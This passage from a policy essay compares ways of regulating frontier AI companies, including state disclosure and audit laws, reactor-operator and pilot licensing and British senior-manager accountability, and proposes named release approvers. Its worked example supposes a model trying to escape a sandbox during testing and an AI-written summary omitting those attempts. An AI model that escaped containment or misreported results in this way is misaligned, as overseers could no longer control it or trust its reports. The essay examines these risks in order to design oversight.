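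The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large company to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles registration more than a license, because the company mainly has to say who owns it and where its offices are. It must also name three contacts to answer the state's questions, but they need no qualifications. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance.

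Illinois comes closest to a rule about individuals. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to assess whether the company has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out its safety rules. A lead auditor must sign the result. Neither the auditor nor the senior staff need a personal license, though the auditing firm must have access to experts on the safety of frontier models.

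The Illinois audit is the only compulsory one of the three, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. But it tests whether companies keep to their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a company with weak standards could pass more easily than one that had promised a lot. The law bars auditors from having a financial interest in the company or being paid according to what they find, but the company still chooses its auditor, as Enron did.

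The fines are small for companies of this size. New York and Illinois can each fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. TrueUp puts Anthropic's revenue at $47 billion a year, or about $1 million every 11 minutes. Anthropic would probably worry more about bad publicity and losing customers.

### Does the federal government already license models?

The federal framework began with a June 2026 executive order that asked companies to share previews of powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order stated that it did not authorize a mandatory license. Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's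 request, and waited until July for permission to release it widely.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. The center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes the administration, but its account of what happened to the two companies supports the description. A company that has seen a competitor lose access to its own market will hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" request.

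The framework is difficult to evaluate because the White House has kept it secret. Conner, who also wrote the center's article, noted in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. It exempts lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Nothing public suggests that it licenses individuals. In practice it works like a company license without published standards, so a company can't know in advance what would satisfy the government, and an outsider can't tell whether the government treats competitors alike.

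### Reactor operators

Some industries regulate the company and also license a few key people. American nuclear power is the strictest example. The company needs a license to run the reactor, and only people with their own license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may work its controls. A senior operator, who holds a higher grade of license, must supervise them. Operators can shut the reactor down if they think it is unsafe, without first asking a manager who may be worried about lost revenue.

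An operator's license is much narrower than a doctor's. It covers a particular plant, lasts six years and ends if the operator leaves the company. Candidates take a written exam and an operating test that includes simulated emergencies, and license holders repeat such tests regularly. The license therefore certifies that a person can run one particular plant. The commission can check this because it knows how that plant should behave.

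The operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had licenses when the plant partly melted down in March 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and was draining cooling water from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. A presidential commission found that their training had been seriously inadequate, and it also blamed a confusing control room, the companies and the regulator. Much the same thing had happened at an Ohio plant in 1977 without serious damage, but a warning about it never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

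After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry introduced better simulators, set up an institute to inspect plants and share lessons, and reformed its training. American plants have had no comparable accident since, but so many things changed together that nobody can say how much the stricter operator exams contributed. Comparing countries doesn't help much either. France, where the power company itself authorizes control-room staff, has also avoided an accident that serious, but such accidents are too rare to show which arrangement is safer.

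### Airline pilots and the 1,500-hour rule

A passenger flight in the United States also requires several permissions. Regulators approve the aircraft's design, the airline holds an operating certificate, and each pilot has a license with a rating for that type of aircraft. The captain has final authority over the flight and can refuse to take off.

There is better evidence about one requirement for pilots, the flying time that airline copilots need. In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain had pulled back on the controls when the stall warning went off, the opposite of what he should have done. Congress responded with a law that led to an increase in the normal minimum in 2013, from 250 hours to 1,500. Former military pilots can qualify with 750 hours, and graduates of approved aviation degrees with 1,000.

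The 1,500-hour requirement would not have kept either Colgan pilot out of the cockpit, because both had more than 2,000 hours. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analyzed the rule before adopting it, it could not find a measurable relationship between the requirement and accidents. The Pilot Source Study, a series of studies by university researchers, compared how new pilots did in training at regional airlines and found that those with fewer hours did at least as well as those with more. Some of the researchers worked at universities that train pilots and would benefit from a lower requirement, and performance in training is not a direct measure of crash risk. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that hours alone make a good pilot.

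Supporters of the rule point out that after the Buffalo crash, American airlines had no crash that killed many people until a collision near Washington killed 67 in January 2025. But more than four of the sixteen years between the two accidents came before the rule took effect. Regulators also improved stall training and made airlines give pilots more rest, and either change could have helped as much as the rule. The evidence for this one expensive entry requirement is weak, as it is for accountants' fifth year of college, but that doesn't suggest airlines could safely do without pilots' licenses.

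### Senior managers in British finance

British banking is a closer model for AI, because it regulates individual managers rather than only the people who operate equipment. Since 2016, banks have needed a regulator's approval to appoint people to certain senior posts, such as chief executive or head of risk. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in that manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. If the punishment is a fine, the bank is not allowed to pay it for the manager. Britain later extended the system to insurers and most other financial firms.

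One case closely resembles a bad software release. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved about five million customers' records to a new computer system in a single weekend. The system failed, locking many customers out of their accounts. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready, without checking thoroughly enough. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, and one of them fined Abarca £81,620 in 2023.

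The case shows that a regulator can find the responsible person in a large technical project if the company has had to name one in advance. It doesn't show that the threat of a personal penalty makes managers careful, since Abarca knew about the rule before the move. The fine came five years later and was small for a senior banker. Losing the right to hold such a job anywhere would deter a frontier AI executive who owns tens of millions of dollars in shares much more than a fine of that size.

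When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, evaluated the system in 2020, about 95 percent of survey respondents said it had improved people's behavior. This is encouraging, but it reflects the opinions of people at firms the authority supervises. The evaluation did not compare failures at similar banks with and without the system. Banks have also complained about slow approvals and paperwork, and in 2025 the Treasury proposed halving the burden while keeping personal accountability.

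### The narrowest workable license

Together, these industries suggest an AI license that would cover only a few named people at each frontier company, such as the chief executive and the heads of training, safety testing and security. Only license holders could approve dangerous steps, but all other work could be done without a license.

The rule would have five parts:

1. All the named approvers must agree in writing before the company starts a very large training run, gives a new model access to the internet or uses it widely inside the company, or releases it.
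2. Each approver has a written area of responsibility and access to all the evidence about it. Any one of them can stop the step.
3. A regulator must accept each approver before he or she takes the job, and can withdraw that permission.
4. An approver who fails to take reasonable steps can be fined or barred from similar posts at every frontier company. The employer may not pay the fine.
5. If an approver refuses, the company must tell the regulator and show the written reasons to any replacement.

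Including the chief executive makes it harder to shift the blame to a safety manager who has no control over the budget. Each person takes personal responsibility, much as an engineer does by sealing a design, but only for their own area, so nobody has to vouch for things they could not have known.

The regulator would have to decide what to test. A minimum number of years in AI would be easy to check but might be as uninformative as pilots' flight hours. A more promising option is the hidden-fault test described earlier, in which candidates decide whether to approve a past release. They could be retested every year, as reactor operators are, but examiners would still have to avoid questions on which experts disagree.

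Companies would also put pressure on their approvers. The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, a congressional committee reported in 2020 that 39 percent of the employees in this role who answered a 2016 company survey had perceived potential undue pressure. Their legal power to refuse approval evidently did not protect them from pressure. The fifth part of the rule would help, because a company that kept replacing its approvers would have to explain why. It would not protect approvers from subtler pressure, such as a poor bonus.

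### One release under three rules

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Friday. Its staff have finished 400 of the 1,000 trials planned to test whether the model stays inside a sandbox, and in two of them it tried to escape. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, that rate of 0.5 percent would mean about 5,000 daily escape attempts. The remaining trials would take three weeks, and a competitor is expected to release its own model next week.

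**Named approvers.** The head of safety testing gets the results and has to sign or refuse. Approving the release with testing unfinished and a known warning sign would be hard to defend as taking reasonable steps, so she refuses. The company can wait three weeks, or release a version that can only answer questions, not use other software. It can also replace her, but her successor would have to read her reasons and risk his own career to overrule them. The rule fails if she never learns of the two attempts, perhaps because an AI-written summary left them out, or if the company chose someone who always signs.

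**A license for every engineer.** The testers run the trials competently and report the results accurately, and an executive then decides to release the model on Friday. No engineer has done bad work, and the executive may not need a license, because setting a release date isn't engineering. If the law also required a licensed engineer to approve the release, the company could look for a willing one among perhaps 2,000 engineers. Any engineer could complain to the board, but boards usually investigate after the event. The license would help more if the testers had been tempted to hide the two attempts, because doing so would have put their careers at risk.

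**Audits alone.** The company releases the model on Friday. If its published framework promised to finish the trials first, an annual auditor would find the violation about six months later on average, and the company might pay a fine. If the framework promised only "appropriate testing", the auditor might find no violation. But a company that expects an audit may keep its promises more carefully, and the auditor can read records from every department, which a board that licenses individuals usually can't.

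The costs can only be illustrated with assumed figures. Suppose ten frontier companies have four approvers each. If each of the 40 approvers spends 200 hours a year on the license, at $1,000 an hour, that would cost $8 million a year. Approvers would also need staff to check the evidence. Giving each approver five full-time assistants, who work 2,000 hours a year at $300 an hour, would add $120 million a year. By comparison, the earlier estimate for licensing 5,000 engineers was $300 million, and audits at an assumed $5 million per company would cost $50 million.

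| | Named approvers | License for every engineer | Company audits alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | About 40 people | About 5,000 people | About 10 companies |
| What is checked | The evidence for each major decision | Training, exams and individual conduct | Whether the company follows its own framework |
| When | Before the decision | At entry, and after a complaint | Once a year |
| Likeliest failure | A compliant approver, or evidence that never reaches her | Nobody is responsible for the whole release | Weak promises, or findings that come too late |
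| Yearly cost, for illustration | About $130 million | About $300 million | About $50 million |

These figures leave out the cost of delays, which could easily be higher. If the new model would have raised a company's revenue by 5 percent, and the company earns $47 billion a year, a three-week wait would cost it about $136 million. That would be a small cost for preventing a serious accident, but the company would lose the same amount if the model turned out to be safe. Approvers would face punishment for an accident but not for lost revenue, so some would probably refuse approval too often.

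Requiring named approvers would also fit existing laws on AI companies better than licensing every engineer. Auditors in Illinois must already assess whether senior staff have enough power to carry out the company's safety rules. If the state gave some of those staff the right to stop a release, auditors could also check how often they used it and what happened to them afterwards.
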